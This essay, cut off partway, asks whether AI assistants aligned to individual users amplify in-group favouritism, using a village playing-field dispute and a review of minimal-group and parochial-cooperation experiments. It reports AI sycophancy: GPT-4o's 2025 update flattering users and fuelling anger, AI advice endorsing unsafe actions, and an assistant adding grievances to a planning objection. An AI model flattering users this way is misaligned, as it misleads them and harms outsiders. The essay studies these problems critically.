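# Do AI assistants aligned to individual users amplify in-group morality?

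## The worry and what would make it true

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft text and increasingly carry out tasks for their users. Their makers try to align them, which means getting them to pursue the goals that people intend. For a personal assistant, those are mostly the user's goals. People tend to treat members of their own groups better than outsiders, which psychologists call in-group favouritism. An assistant that adopts its user's moral outlook may also adopt this favouritism and bring it into advice, letters and negotiations. Whether this would deepen division between groups depends on human psychology as much as on the software.

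For example, a villager might ask an assistant for help in a dispute over a playing field that her old village shares with a new housing estate. The estate's families have asked the council for half of the weekend slots, but she thinks the field belongs to the people who raised the money for it. An assistant that follows her outlook would tell her that the village has a strong claim and explain why. It would write a letter to the council that makes the village's case as strongly as possible and doesn't mention that the estate's children have nowhere else to play. If she let it negotiate the timetable with the estate's assistant, it would hold out for Saturday mornings and concede the hours nobody wants. None of this would be a malfunction, because she would be getting the help she asked for.

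Something close to the letter-writing has already happened. The newsletter article *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes an objector to 160 new homes who accidentally sent the council their whole ChatGPT conversation instead of the finished letter. ChatGPT had drafted a letter from the objector's own concerns and helped link them to planning policy. When the objector asked if there was anything else to add, it listed flood risk, heritage, community identity and the cumulative impact of development, none of which had apparently worried the objector before. This is a single anecdote from a critic of AI-written objections, but it shows an assistant adding to a partisan's grievances.

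### Favouritism, and alignment with whom

Psychologists use "intergroup bias" for the general habit of judging one's own group more favourably than others. As *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI* (2023), a paper on human–robot interaction, explains, the bias can appear as favouring the in-group, as running down the out-group, or as both. A little notation keeps these apart. Suppose a person ranks outcomes by

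V = own welfare + a × (insiders' welfare) + b × (outsiders' welfare).

Parochial morality is an outlook in which a is larger than b, and in-group favouritism is the behaviour that tends to follow. Out-group hostility is a willingness to harm outsiders. It appears in its purest form when b is below zero, so that an outsider's loss counts as a gain. The villager need not be hostile, since she may wish the estate well and still fight for Saturday mornings. Universal cooperation means giving something up to benefit both insiders and outsiders, and it requires both a and b to be well above zero.

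In *Aligned with Whom?*, the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit (2022) distinguish direct from social alignment. A directly aligned AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it harms anyone else. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference lies in externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor receive compensation. A directly aligned assistant would maximise V using the villager's own a and b. On a utilitarian standard, one of several that Korinek and Balwit discuss, a socially aligned one would give everyone's welfare equal weight. The two kinds of alignment coincide if the operator is a perfect altruist. A parochial user is altruistic only towards her own village, so her directly aligned assistant would promote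 the village's welfare and give very little weight to the estate's losses.

Whether a harmful system has also failed its operator depends on what the operator really wants. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it makes political polarization worse. If Mark finds out and carries on, social alignment has failed. If the result dismays him, direct alignment has failed too, because the goal he gave the system left out other things he cared about. By the same reasoning, if the villager would be ashamed of the letter on rereading it, the assistant has served her badly even by her own standards.

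Social alignment permits taking sides. Korinek and Balwit tie it to the choices on which society broadly agrees, and they accept that society disagrees on many questions. Their example is two fiercely competing corporations, each with an AI system that takes market share from the other. Society permits this, within the law, so both systems can count as socially aligned. Councils likewise expect residents to argue for their own village. A single one-sided letter may therefore be compatible with social alignment, but it is harder to say what happens when everyone has an assistant that writes such letters. Jonker (2023) argues that AI safety research has neglected the impact of systems that work as intended.

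### "Me against us" and "us against them"

Loyalty to a group is usually a virtue, so the worry is about well-meaning people with good tools as well as bad ones. In *Deep Pragmatism*, the Harvard psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene (2013) separates two problems of cooperation. The first is "me against us", as in the "tragedy of the commons", where herders who share a pasture each gain by adding animals until the grass gives out. In a laboratory version, four people get $10 each and can keep the money or put it in a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each leaves with $20. Someone who keeps the $10 while the other three contribute leaves with $25, so each person gains by being selfish even though the group does best when nobody is.

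Greene and his colleagues found that people contributed more money when they had to decide quickly. Greene takes this as a sign that gut feelings such as guilt, gratitude and concern for others solve "me against us" problems fairly well, at least for some people. In the talk transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Moral Tribes* (2013), he adds that the effect is missing among people who do not trust those they deal with in daily life.

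"Us against them" arises when groups that each cooperate well internally, but on different terms, have to live alongside each other. Greene thinks intuition misleads people in this situation. Human Journey's *Moral Tribes* quotes him as saying that the feelings that lead people to put "us" ahead of "me" also lead them to put "us" ahead of "them", in values as well as interests. People have trouble seeing this bias in themselves because standing up for their group feels unselfish.

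His evidence on this half is weaker. Greene and a student, Jay Musen, asked people to imagine a typhoon striking a poor country. About 60 percent said they had an obligation to help if they were on holiday there, and about 30 percent said so if a friend was there and showed them the same scenes by phone. The victims were strangers in both versions, so the experiment showed that moral feeling weakens with distance but did not test the effect of group membership. Greene's explanation is that people evolved to care about a small tribe and to compete with everyone else. This is an interpretation, and he concedes that he cannot prove the alternative wrong.

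His remedy is to stop trusting gut reactions in disputes between groups and to reason slowly and impartially. An assistant could help the villager do that, but it could just as easily give her better arguments for her first reaction.

### How an assistant comes to fit its user

Part of the fit comes from training on people's approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that had been trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within three days. The company concluded that user feedback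 can favour agreeable answers, and that adding the ratings, along with other changes, had weakened the signal that was restraining flattery.

A model can learn from this kind of approval to side with whoever is asking, but not to favour the village over the estate, because the approval comes from many different users.

Companies also give their models written instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, from "root" rules that nobody can override down to "guidelines" that a user's history can override without the user asking. OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the lowest level, partly to avoid paternalism. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes "principals", for whom Claude acts, from other people whose interests it should still take into account. In one of its examples, Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent that represents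 someone else. In the playing-field dispute, the villager, but not the estate's families, would be a principal. Both documents limit what a user can demand, but within those limits they steer the assistant towards serving the person it works for.

Memory of past conversations gives an assistant details such as the user's village, neighbours and quarrels. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement in some models, but finds no such increase from user context in GPT 5.1. How far answers move with the user's views differs between models and has to be measured.

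### Three meanings of "amplify"

Suppose the villager's assistant does fit her closely. To say that it amplifies her partiality could mean three different things.

**The user becomes more partial.** In the notation above, the gap between a and b widens. After a month of sympathetic conversation, the villager cares less about the estate's children than she did before. Researchers would look for this in her attitudes or in how she divides money between insiders and outsiders.

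**The same partiality has more effect on outsiders.** Her a and b stay the same, but she can do more to act on them. The planning newsletter reports that a resident in the Midlands sent more than 500 objection emails about one application, all seemingly AI-generated. They included an error-filled 160-page "report" on the applicant's 35-page transport statement. This didn't require anyone's values to change. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) builds a formal model around this kind of channel, in which people's preferences stay fixed during an interaction while AI changes the actions open to them, and therefore the responses and payoffs.

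**Groups drift further apart.** The village and the estate may come to regard each other less warmly and find it harder to strike a bargain. This can happen without any user's attitudes hardening first, for instance if a ruthlessly negotiated timetable leaves the estate resentful. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes how help that makes sense for each user can leave users worse off collectively. Users do best overall if all the assistants cooperate, but each assistant can gain more for its own user by defecting while the others cooperate. A technology can also increase cooperation at first but make cooperative preferences rarer over time, and so reduce demand for itself, as in the model in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*.

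### Compared with what?

Each of these claims needs a comparison, and the choice can reverse the answer.

Comparing the villager with someone who has no assistant measures the technology's whole effect, including the help it gives people who write badly or cannot pay for advice. Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, points out that developers have long had professional consultants while residents had none, and that AI has narrowed the gap. Some of the extra effect on outsiders may therefore correct that imbalance. The size of the effect depends on who reads the letters. Planning officers are supposed to weigh an objection on its merits however often it arrives, but Duck observes that the number of objections carries political weight with elected councillors.

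We can isolate the effect of fitting an assistant to its user by comparing it with a neutral assistant that is just as fluent but doesn't adjust to which side the user is on. If the neutral assistant would have written an equally one-sided letter on request, then the request caused the one-sidedness.

The most realistic comparison is with the friends and media the user would otherwise turn to. A villager who closes the chat window may open the village Facebook group, where the talk could be much less restrained. The available evidence on this comparison counts against assistants, but only indirectly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research on personal advice in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. But the humans in that research were giving advice on personal problems, and the villager's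 allies in the middle of a quarrel may be even more indulgent.

### Reflecting a user's values and flattering them

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or fair judgement support. For factual claims, it can be defined exactly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic when the user's claim is false, as when a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, but not when the claim is true.

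The question of who deserves the playing field has no y*. For such disputes, *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, defines "value-level" sycophancy as consistently taking the user's side in moral or social dilemmas regardless of context. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes another approach, which is to change only the user's stated position and see whether the model's judgement changes. In the playing field dispute, a villager and an estate resident would each ask the assistant who is in the right. The assistant may properly write them different letters, since each asked for an advocate. If it also tells each of them that the other side is being unreasonable, it is flattering both.

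Reflecting a person's values faithfully is harder than it sounds, because those values are rarely uniform. The villager may put her neighbours first and also believe in fair dealing, and an assistant that reflected only her loyalty to neighbours would misrepresent her. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a related objection to treating alignment with one person as satisfying that person's preferences, since preferences change and can conflict across contexts. They propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant instead.

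Still, some users' deepest values are parochial, and an assistant could reflect those values accurately, without factual errors or flattery, and still work against outsiders. Eliminating sycophancy would remove one way assistants might make users more partial, but users who were already partial would still have a capable advocate.

For the worry to come true, people must favour their own group in ways that matter to outsiders, and assistants must pick up that favouritism and act on it. Acting on it must either make users more partial or give their existing partiality more force, through the messages assistants write and the deals they make. The effects must add up across many users instead of cancelling out, and leave groups further apart than whatever the assistants replaced would have.

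## How people come to favour their own group

The villager has obvious reasons to side with her village. She knows the people who raised the money for the playing field, and the estate's families want something she would have to give up. Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues removed reasons like these to see whether people would still favour their own side. People did, and psychologists have argued ever since about why. The reason matters for assistants because accurate information could change the villager's partiality if it rests on a belief about how the estate's families will behave, but not if she simply cares less about them.

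### Groups with nothing behind them

Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in the textbook chapter *Minimal Group Effect*, describe experiments in which boys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he belonged to, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group. The groups seemed to be based on the boys' answers, but the experimenters assigned them at random, and no boy knew who else was in his group. Each boy then divided money between other boys, never himself, knowing only their code numbers and group labels.

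The boys chose from tables of paired amounts. Suppose a boy could give an insider 7 points and an outsider 1, give each of them 13, or give the insider 19 and the outsider 25. The last option gives both recipients the most. The first gives the insider the least but puts him ahead of the outsider.

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, found that the boys they studied favoured their own group when handing out real rewards and penalties. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016) explain in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* that Tajfel was struck by the boys' willingness to accept less for their own group if that meant beating the other group. The boys also made many fair choices, and Tajfel originally called their behaviour "a compromise between fairness and favouring one's own group".

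Suppose a boy gives weight a to an insider's points and weight b to an outsider's. If he prefers 7 points for the insider and 1 for the outsider to 19 and 25, he gives up 12 points for the insider and takes 24 from the outsider. That makes sense only if b is below −a/2, which would count as out-group hostility. But he may have had nothing against the outsider and simply wanted his side to win, and his choice doesn't show which motive he had.

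Tajfel and Turner (1979) contrasted these results with the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's studies at holiday camps, where the camp authorities set up a contest that only one group of boys could win. Such a contest is often enough to make people discriminate, but Tajfel's experiments showed that people also discriminate without one.

### Caring more about insiders, or expecting more from them

Tajfel and his colleagues developed social identity theory to explain this. People's groups are part of how they see themselves, so they want their own group to compare well with others. In an experiment where money is the only thing to compare, they give their group more of it. People don't always favour their own group, however. Tajfel and Turner reviewed cases in which members of low-status groups favoured the group above them, because they could not leave their own group and saw the ranking as stable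 and legitimate.

The main alternative is bounded generalized reciprocity, which the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues developed. On this account, people who help one member of their group expect help from other members, and those who refuse risk a bad reputation and perhaps exclusion. People don't have the same expectation of outsiders, so they have less to gain by helping them.

*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) describes social identity as largely about preferences and bounded generalized reciprocity as largely about beliefs. If social identity explains the villager's behaviour, she wants the village to do better than the estate. If reciprocity does, she stands up for her neighbours because she expects them to stand up for her, and she doubts that the estate's families would.

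Yamagishi and three colleagues tested the two accounts in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Karp, Jin et al., 1993) by changing how people were paid. Tajfel's boys couldn't give themselves money, but each took home whatever the others had given him. A boy might therefore favour insiders in the hope that they were favouring him. This could not work, because nobody's private choices affected anyone else's, but the researchers argued that the set-up misled people into thinking it could. When the experimenter instead paid participants a fixed sum that didn't depend on other people, the favouritism disappeared.

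An experiment by Rabbie and colleagues, which Durrheim and colleagues review, supports the same conclusion. Participants who learned that only allocations made by outsiders would count towards their pay gave more to outsiders. Belonging to a group was not enough to make them favour it when their pay depended on the other group.

Other experiments are harder to explain by reciprocity. Gaertner and Insko found that men favoured insiders only when their own rewards depended on others, while women favoured them either way. Simpson used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by being selfish but both do better if they cooperate. The second player moved after the first, so had nothing to fear and nothing further to gain from cooperating, yet still favoured insiders. Yamagishi and Mifune suspected that such players were protecting their reputation. They had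 people divide money with a recipient who had no say. The givers favoured insiders when both people knew each other's group, but not when the recipient didn't know the giver's group and so couldn't see a stingy giver as letting the group down.

Durrheim and colleagues doubt that experimenters can fully separate the two accounts. Simply putting people into groups leads them to think their fortunes are linked, and linking their fortunes leads them to think of themselves as a group. Karp and colleagues' result is still strong evidence that expectations matter, but it doesn't show that preferences never do.

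### How large the effect is

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) pooled the experimental evidence in *In-group favoritism in cooperation* and found that people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders. The average gap (d = 0.32) was about a third of a standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely people's choices vary. If the choices follow a bell curve, a randomly picked decision about an insider would be more cooperative than one about an outsider roughly 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no favouritism.

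Favouritism was small (d = 0.19) in dictator games, where one person divides some money and the other has to accept the result. It was more than twice as large (d = 0.42) in games where each person's payoff depended on what the others did. It was also stronger when both people knew each other's group than when only one did, and when they chose at the same time instead of in turn. People who choose at the same time have to guess what the other will do, and knowing that they share a group helps them guess.

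These results fit reciprocity well, except for the 0.19, where the recipient can't act and so can't return a favour. Some of that 0.19 may reflect concern for reputation, as Yamagishi and Mifune's experiment suggests. The most natural reading is that people have a modest preference for insiders, and that expecting cooperation from them adds at least as much again.

Most of these experiments involved people from a limited range of countries. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, surveyed 18,411 people to test whether favouritism towards compatriots is more widespread. Each participant played 12 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a different partner. Both players started with 10 units and could give any number to the other, and the experimenters doubled whatever they gave. If both gave everything, each would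 end with 20. If one gave everything and the other nothing, the first would end with nothing and the second with 30. Each participant's partners included compatriots, foreigners and people of unstated nationality.

People gave more to compatriots, with an overall d of 0.22. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations and in the same direction in the other three. National estimates ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, but individuals within a nation differed from each other far more than nations did. Most participants played for imaginary money. In Brazil, India and Poland, researchers randomly assigned some people to play for real money, and favouritism was no different.

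Romano and colleagues also tested whether concern for reputation explains why people favour compatriots. In half of the rounds, participants knew that the researchers would publish their choices online under a pseudonym. This made people more generous to everyone, but it did not increase their favouritism towards compatriots. That counts against the idea that people favour insiders mainly to look good, although publishing choices under a pseudonym is a weak test of how people act when those around them know who they are. Participants did expect more cooperation from compatriots, and those with higher expectations favoured compatriots more. The evidence therefore supports the reciprocity account's claim about expectations better than its claim about reputation.

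### Kind people can be more partial

In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) studied artificial groups. They recruited 1,850 people and kept 1,792. They used a colour task to sort participants into teams and had them compete against a member of the other team for a bonus. Participants then made a long series of choices between a selfish option, which paid them the most, and a generous one, which paid them slightly less and the other person much more. Webcams tracked where participants looked on the screen.

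The odds that a participant chose the generous option were 4.57 times as high when the other person was a teammate. For example, someone who was generous to outsiders one time in five would be generous to teammates slightly more than half the time. Favouritism appeared in every country, but its strength varied a lot and tended to be greater where governments were less effective. Romano and colleagues found no such link for favouritism towards compatriots.

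Karp and colleagues' objection may apply here too. The recipients had no way to respond, which seems to count against the reciprocity account, but part of participants' own pay depended on other people's decisions, as it had for Tajfel's boys. Participants had also just competed against the other team, which may help to explain why the effect was so large.

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup also measured how much each person generally cared about other people's payoffs. People who cared more discriminated more between teammates and outsiders. The odds ratio for this interaction was 1.36, although the pattern reversed in some countries. Kindness and partiality can go together. Suppose that everyone values an outsider's welfare half as much as an insider's. A selfish person who gives insiders a weight of a = 0.2 and outsiders a weight of b = 0.1 has a gap of 0.1 between the two. A kind person with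 a = 0.8 and b = 0.4 has a gap of 0.4. The kind person treats outsiders better than the selfish person does, but also favours insiders by a larger amount.

A villager who is unusually good to her neighbours may therefore be one of the more partial people in the dispute. An assistant that took on her concern for others would also divide it as she does. But the estate might fare even worse with a user who cared about nobody, which a comparison with only impartial people would miss.

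In about 53 percent of the rounds, webcam data showed that participants never looked at the information about the other person's team, which suggests that many people don't seek out group differences. In a final game, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to know the other person's team, then told many of them regardless of their answer. Those who had wanted to know gave outsiders about 10 percent less than teammates, while those who had not wanted to know showed no statistically significant favouritism. Someone who asks an assistant for help against the housing estate has already brought the group division into the request.

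### A game that separates helping from harming

None of these games clearly separated harming outsiders from helping insiders. In 1906 the sociologist William Graham Sumner argued that groups form to compete for scarce resources, which implies that loyalty inside a group and hostility towards outsiders grow together. Brewer (1999), in *Ingroup love or outgroup hate?*, argued that people's attachment to their own group does not depend on conflict with another, and asked when that attachment becomes tied to hatred of outsiders.

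*"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) describes a game designed to distinguish the desire to help one's own group from the desire to harm another. When the only way to help insiders also harmed outsiders, participants put about 30 percent of their money towards it. When they could help insiders just as much without the harm, they put only about 6 percent towards the harmful option. Most people had apparently accepted the harm in order to help their own side.

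This game had no option that helped everyone, so people who wanted to help everyone might have settled for helping insiders. The newer Intergroup Parochial and Universal Cooperation game adds one. *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* (Grigoryan, Seo and colleagues, 2023) used a version with two groups of four, in which each person divided 10 units between four pools. The table shows how one unit in each pool changes everyone's payoff. The last column is calculated from those payoffs for a user who weights their own payoff at 1, each of the three fellow insiders' payoffs at a and each of the four outsiders' payoffs at b.

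| Use of one unit | User | Each fellow insider | Each outsider | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Help insiders only | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 1.5a |
| Help insiders, harm outsiders | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 + 1.5a − b |
| Help everyone | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 + 1.2a + 1.6b |

Helping everyone beats helping only insiders when

0.4 + 1.2a + 1.6b > 0.5 + 1.5a,

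which simplifies to b > 0.0625 + 0.1875a. For a user who values fellow insiders as much as themselves, so that a = 1, the threshold is b = 0.25. Moving a unit from the insiders' pool to the universal pool costs each of the four people in the user's group 0.1, or 0.4 in total, and brings the outsiders 1.6. At four units gained for every unit lost, outsiders need to count only a quarter as much as insiders for the move to be worthwhile.

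A user can therefore be strongly parochial and still choose universal cooperation. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, helping everyone is worth 2.08 per unit, compared with 2 for helping only insiders. An impartial but rather selfish user with a = b = 0.2 would keep the money, because helping everyone would be worth only 0.96 per unit.

The user will prefer the option that also harms outsiders to the one that only helps insiders if, and only if, b is negative, whatever the value of a. Both options help the user's own group equally, so the user has to want the harm itself. If all eight people put everything into the harmful pool, each would end with 10 units, the same as if they had all kept their money. Each would have 20 if they all helped only insiders, and 32 if they all helped everyone.

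In a British study of 350 people by Grigoryan and colleagues, participants were supposedly grouped by their taste in art. On average, they put 3.5 of their 10 units of money into helping everyone, 3.2 into helping insiders and 1.0 into the harmful pool, and kept 2.3. Helping everyone received the largest share, even though outsiders had done nothing to earn the help.

If a person's a and b are fixed, other people's plans should not affect their choice in this game, because each unit has the same effect whatever anyone else does. In practice, people tended to put more into a pool if they expected insiders to do so, while their expectations of outsiders hardly mattered. They may have been conforming to what they thought their group would do, or they may have assumed that people like them would choose as they did, in which case the expectation followed from the choice. Either way, people's beliefs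 about their own side deserve as much attention as their beliefs about the other. An assistant might influence the villager more by telling her that her neighbours were willing to share the field than by describing the estate favourably.

### When the groups disagree about right and wrong

Moral disagreements start feuds more often than differences in artistic taste do. If sharing a morality is enough to make people want to harm outsiders, an assistant that reinforces its user's moral outlook would be more dangerous than one that merely helps a football fan or a loyal employee.

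Parker and Janoff-Bulman (2013) compared real groups based on views about abortion or political affiliation with groups based on sports clubs and universities. Grigoryan and colleagues report that, in this study, members of the moral and political groups felt more negative emotions towards the other side. The finding concerns feelings, which people don't always act on.

In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) had groups of three play against each other for real money. Each participant could keep €40 or spend it to give €20 to everyone in their own group, themselves included. In one version, they could also take €20 from each member of the other group when they spent the money. In another, they could instead give each member of the other group €20, at no extra cost to themselves or their own group.

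Among 395 fans of four German football clubs, 23 percent chose to harm the other group. Fans who faced their club's fiercest rivals were no more likely to do so, but 60 percent of them withheld help when they could have given it for free. Among 1,550 students who supported mainstream German parties, strong political rivalry likewise made people less willing to help without making them significantly more willing to harm.

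The exception was the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party that the students saw as morally different from their own. When they faced NPD supporters, about half of those who contributed to their group chose the option that also harmed the outsiders. When contributors could help the outsiders for free, 85 percent did not. Anyone with b above zero should give free help, so these students either placed no value on the outsiders' gains or preferred that they get nothing. Yet many people who would withhold help from NPD supporters apparently would not take money from them. A single weight on outsiders does not capture this difference between harming and failing to help. The villager's letter, which omits the fact that the estate's children have nowhere else to play, is closer to failing to help.

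These students objected to the NPD's history and aims as well as its different moral principles. Grigoryan and colleagues therefore tried to isolate the effect of shared morality by using artificial groups. Participants in their main experiments filled in a questionnaire about moral beliefs. The researchers told some of them that people in their group used similar criteria to judge right and wrong, and that the other group used different criteria. They told others that the groups differed in their taste in art. Everyone then played the game with four pools.

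In the first of these experiments, with 396 people, the moral groups kept less for themselves than the art groups, gave more to insiders and more to everyone, and put less into harming outsiders. In the British replication, the groups' behaviour did not differ significantly. When the results were pooled with a smaller pilot study, the moral groups showed more universal cooperation (g = 0.22, on a scale similar to d), but there was no significant difference in harm.

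I would put more weight on the finding about harm than on the one about universal cooperation.

In the first experiment, only the people in the moral groups filled in the questionnaire, and thinking about morality may itself have made them more generous. In the British study, everyone filled it in, and the difference in universal cooperation was no longer statistically significant. Neither experiment found any sign of extra harm.

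Shared morality did change how people felt. In the British study, participants in the moral groups rated insiders about 19 points higher than outsiders on a 100-point scale, compared with 9 points in the art groups. Most of the difference came from warmer ratings of insiders. Studies that judge an assistant's effects by asking users how they feel about each side therefore can't treat a wider gap in warmth as proof of greater hostility.

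The payoffs don't explain why the students treated the NPD so much worse. People were readier to help outsiders in Grigoryan and colleagues' game, where helping had a cost, than in Weisel and Böhm's, where it had none. Grigoryan and colleagues think threat explains the difference. Their participants knew only that the other group used "different criteria", which threatened nobody. In a dispute over abortion, each side wants laws that the other considers deeply wrong, so each loses if the other succeeds. This explanation fits both sets of results, but their experiments didn't vary threat, so they couldn't test it directly.

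The playing field has some of the same features. If a Saturday morning is worth as much to the estate as to the village, the village loses as much by giving it up as the estate gains. The villager would then give it up willingly only if she valued the estate's families at least as much as her neighbours, whereas in the game with four pools a quarter as much was enough. Each side may also feel it is in the right. If the villager came to see the estate as a threat to the village, she might start to want its families to lose.

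## What makes favouritism toward one's group weaker or stronger

How much people favour insiders depends partly on their circumstances. Researchers have changed those circumstances one at a time, for instance by making favouritism harm outsiders, recording how people treat outsiders, or bringing the groups together. Some of these changes have large effects during an experiment. Few researchers have checked whether the effects last, and those who did mostly found that they shrink within weeks or months.

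### When outsiders pay for it

In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018) tested whether people help their own side less when doing so costs outsiders money. They put students in Amsterdam into teams of four and gave each student 10 units, worth €1 each if kept. A unit put in the team's pool paid each of the team's four members €0.50. A unit put in the collective pool paid €0.25 to each of the eight people in both teams. For about half the students, chosen at random, each unit put in the team's pool also cost every member of the other team €0.25.

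Students whose contributions to their team's pool harmed nobody gave an average of 3.7 units, compared with 2.8 among those whose contributions harmed outsiders. A second experiment found almost the same drop, which came from students who had preferred equal shares in an earlier task. More selfish students gave about the same amount whether or not it harmed outsiders.

The weights a and b show why. A unit in the team's pool is worth the same as in the game with four pools, 0.5 + 1.5a, less b if it harms outsiders, so the harm doesn't matter to someone with b = 0. A unit in the collective pool is worth 0.25 + 0.75a + b, so helping everyone beats helping the team when

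b > 0.25 + 0.75a without the harm, and
b > 0.125 + 0.375a with it.

The harm therefore halves the weight a person must give outsiders before helping everyone becomes the better choice. For a student who values teammates as much as herself (a = 1), that weight falls from 1 to 0.5.

In a third experiment, 169 people each had €10 and could put money into a team pool that didn't harm outsiders, a team pool that did, and a collective pool that helped everyone. On average, they put €2.94 into the harmless team pool, €0.91 into the harmful one and €2.11 into the collective pool. Kinder people avoided the harmful pool more strongly. But when Aaldering and colleagues raised the collective pool's payout, kind people gave just as much to their own team as before. They seem to have cared more about not hurting outsiders than about helping them.

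A tiring colour-naming task before the decision made no difference, so this restraint doesn't seem to require much careful thought. It does require knowing about the harm, which all the participants did. The experiments varied whether helping the team did any harm, but never compared people who had noticed the harm with people who hadn't. If the villager hasn't considered where the estate's children will play, pointing this out may have a similar effect, provided she cares at all about their welfare.

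### What the rest of the group will think

In the survey of 42 nations, publishing people's choices made them more generous to everyone without changing how much they favoured compatriots. A reputation can affect favouritism if it shows how someone treats each group. Simpson, Montgomery and Melamed (2023), in *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members*, put 1,073 Democrats and Republicans into 40 online networks. In every round, participants could send each partner up to 50 units, which the experimenters doubled. Every four rounds, they saw how much people had given on average in the last three rounds, and could then drop one partner and invite another.

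In some networks, participants couldn't see each other's party. In the rest they could, and depending on the network, a person's record showed a single average for everyone they had dealt with, only how they had treated their own party, or a separate score for each party.

Participants preferred insiders who had treated the other party well, although social identity theory suggests that people might punish insiders for such generosity and that separate scores could therefore increase favouritism. Networks with separate scores ended up significantly less segregated by party than those with either of the other two kinds of record. They were not significantly more segregated than networks where nobody knew anyone's party, but forty networks is a small number for ruling out a modest difference.

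Where the records covered only people's own party, an outsider needed a score 23 points higher than an insider's to have the same chance of an invitation. By the end of the experiment, people in all the networks were giving outsiders about as much as insiders, but those in the more segregated networks had fewer partners from the other party. Measuring only how people treated their remaining partners would have missed this difference.

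Participants in this game benefited considerably from cooperating, whichever party their partner supported. Simpson and colleagues warn that the results might not hold where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in a sports match. They didn't measure whether participants came to like the other party more.

People are also influenced by what their own group approves of. In Çoksan and Sağlamöz (2025), *Egalitarian norms can deflate identity-bias link in real-life groups*, Turkish football fans joined an online chat with three scripted participants they believed were fellow fans. All three argued either that the league should share its advertising money equally between clubs or that their own club should get more. The real fan replied last and then divided three sums between their own club and 17 others.

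In an analysis of 134 fans, they gave their own club an average of about 9.8 million lira after hearing calls for favouritism, compared with 5.5 million after hearing calls for equality. An equal share would have averaged 3 million, so calls for equality cut the excess by more than half but didn't eliminate it. The fans had just stated their views in front of the others, so some may simply have wanted to be consistent with what they had said. The experiment didn't test whether the effect lasted.

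Çoksan and Sağlamöz also expected a norm of equality to weaken the link between identifying with a group and favouring it. They told some fans that they were typical supporters and others that they were unusual. The "typical" fans favoured their club by 3.1 million lira more than the "unusual" fans after the favouritism chat, but by only 0.7 million more after the equality chat. This fits the prediction, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.177). The predicted pattern did appear in a second analysis, which used fans' own ratings of their identification and of the norm, and in an earlier survey of 188 fans. The researchers did not control those ratings, so they are weaker evidence about cause.

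The scripts called for equality rather than fairness because people can describe a larger share as fair if their group contributed more. The villager does this when she argues that her neighbours paid for the field. A general reminder to be fair might make her case seem stronger to her.

### When insiders are rivals

Competition within a group can reverse favouritism toward its members. In *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism*, Zuo, Chen and Zhao (2018) used Tajfel's dot-guessing method to divide 139 students into groups of three. Depending on the version, a bonus of 10 yuan went either to the highest scorer in each group or to anyone who passed a set score. Each student also divided points between an unnamed member of their own group and an unnamed outsider, knowing that this would not change their own score.

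Across eight tables of choices, students gave insiders a total of about 21 points more than outsiders when there was no competition, but gave outsiders about 13 points more when there was. In a second experiment with 130 people, insiders got 24 points more without competition and outsiders got 17 points more with it, and a strong sense of belonging to the group did not prevent this reversal.

Zuo and colleagues argue that competition stopped people from expecting insiders to return favours. A simpler explanation is that points given to an insider could help a rival win the bonus. Students therefore had a selfish reason to withhold points from their own group, and outsiders benefited because they were competing for a different prize. Favouritism could disappear without anyone caring more about outsiders. Similarly, if the villagers quarrelled with each other over who should use the field,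 the villager might become less loyal to her neighbours without becoming any fonder of the estate.

### Belonging to something larger

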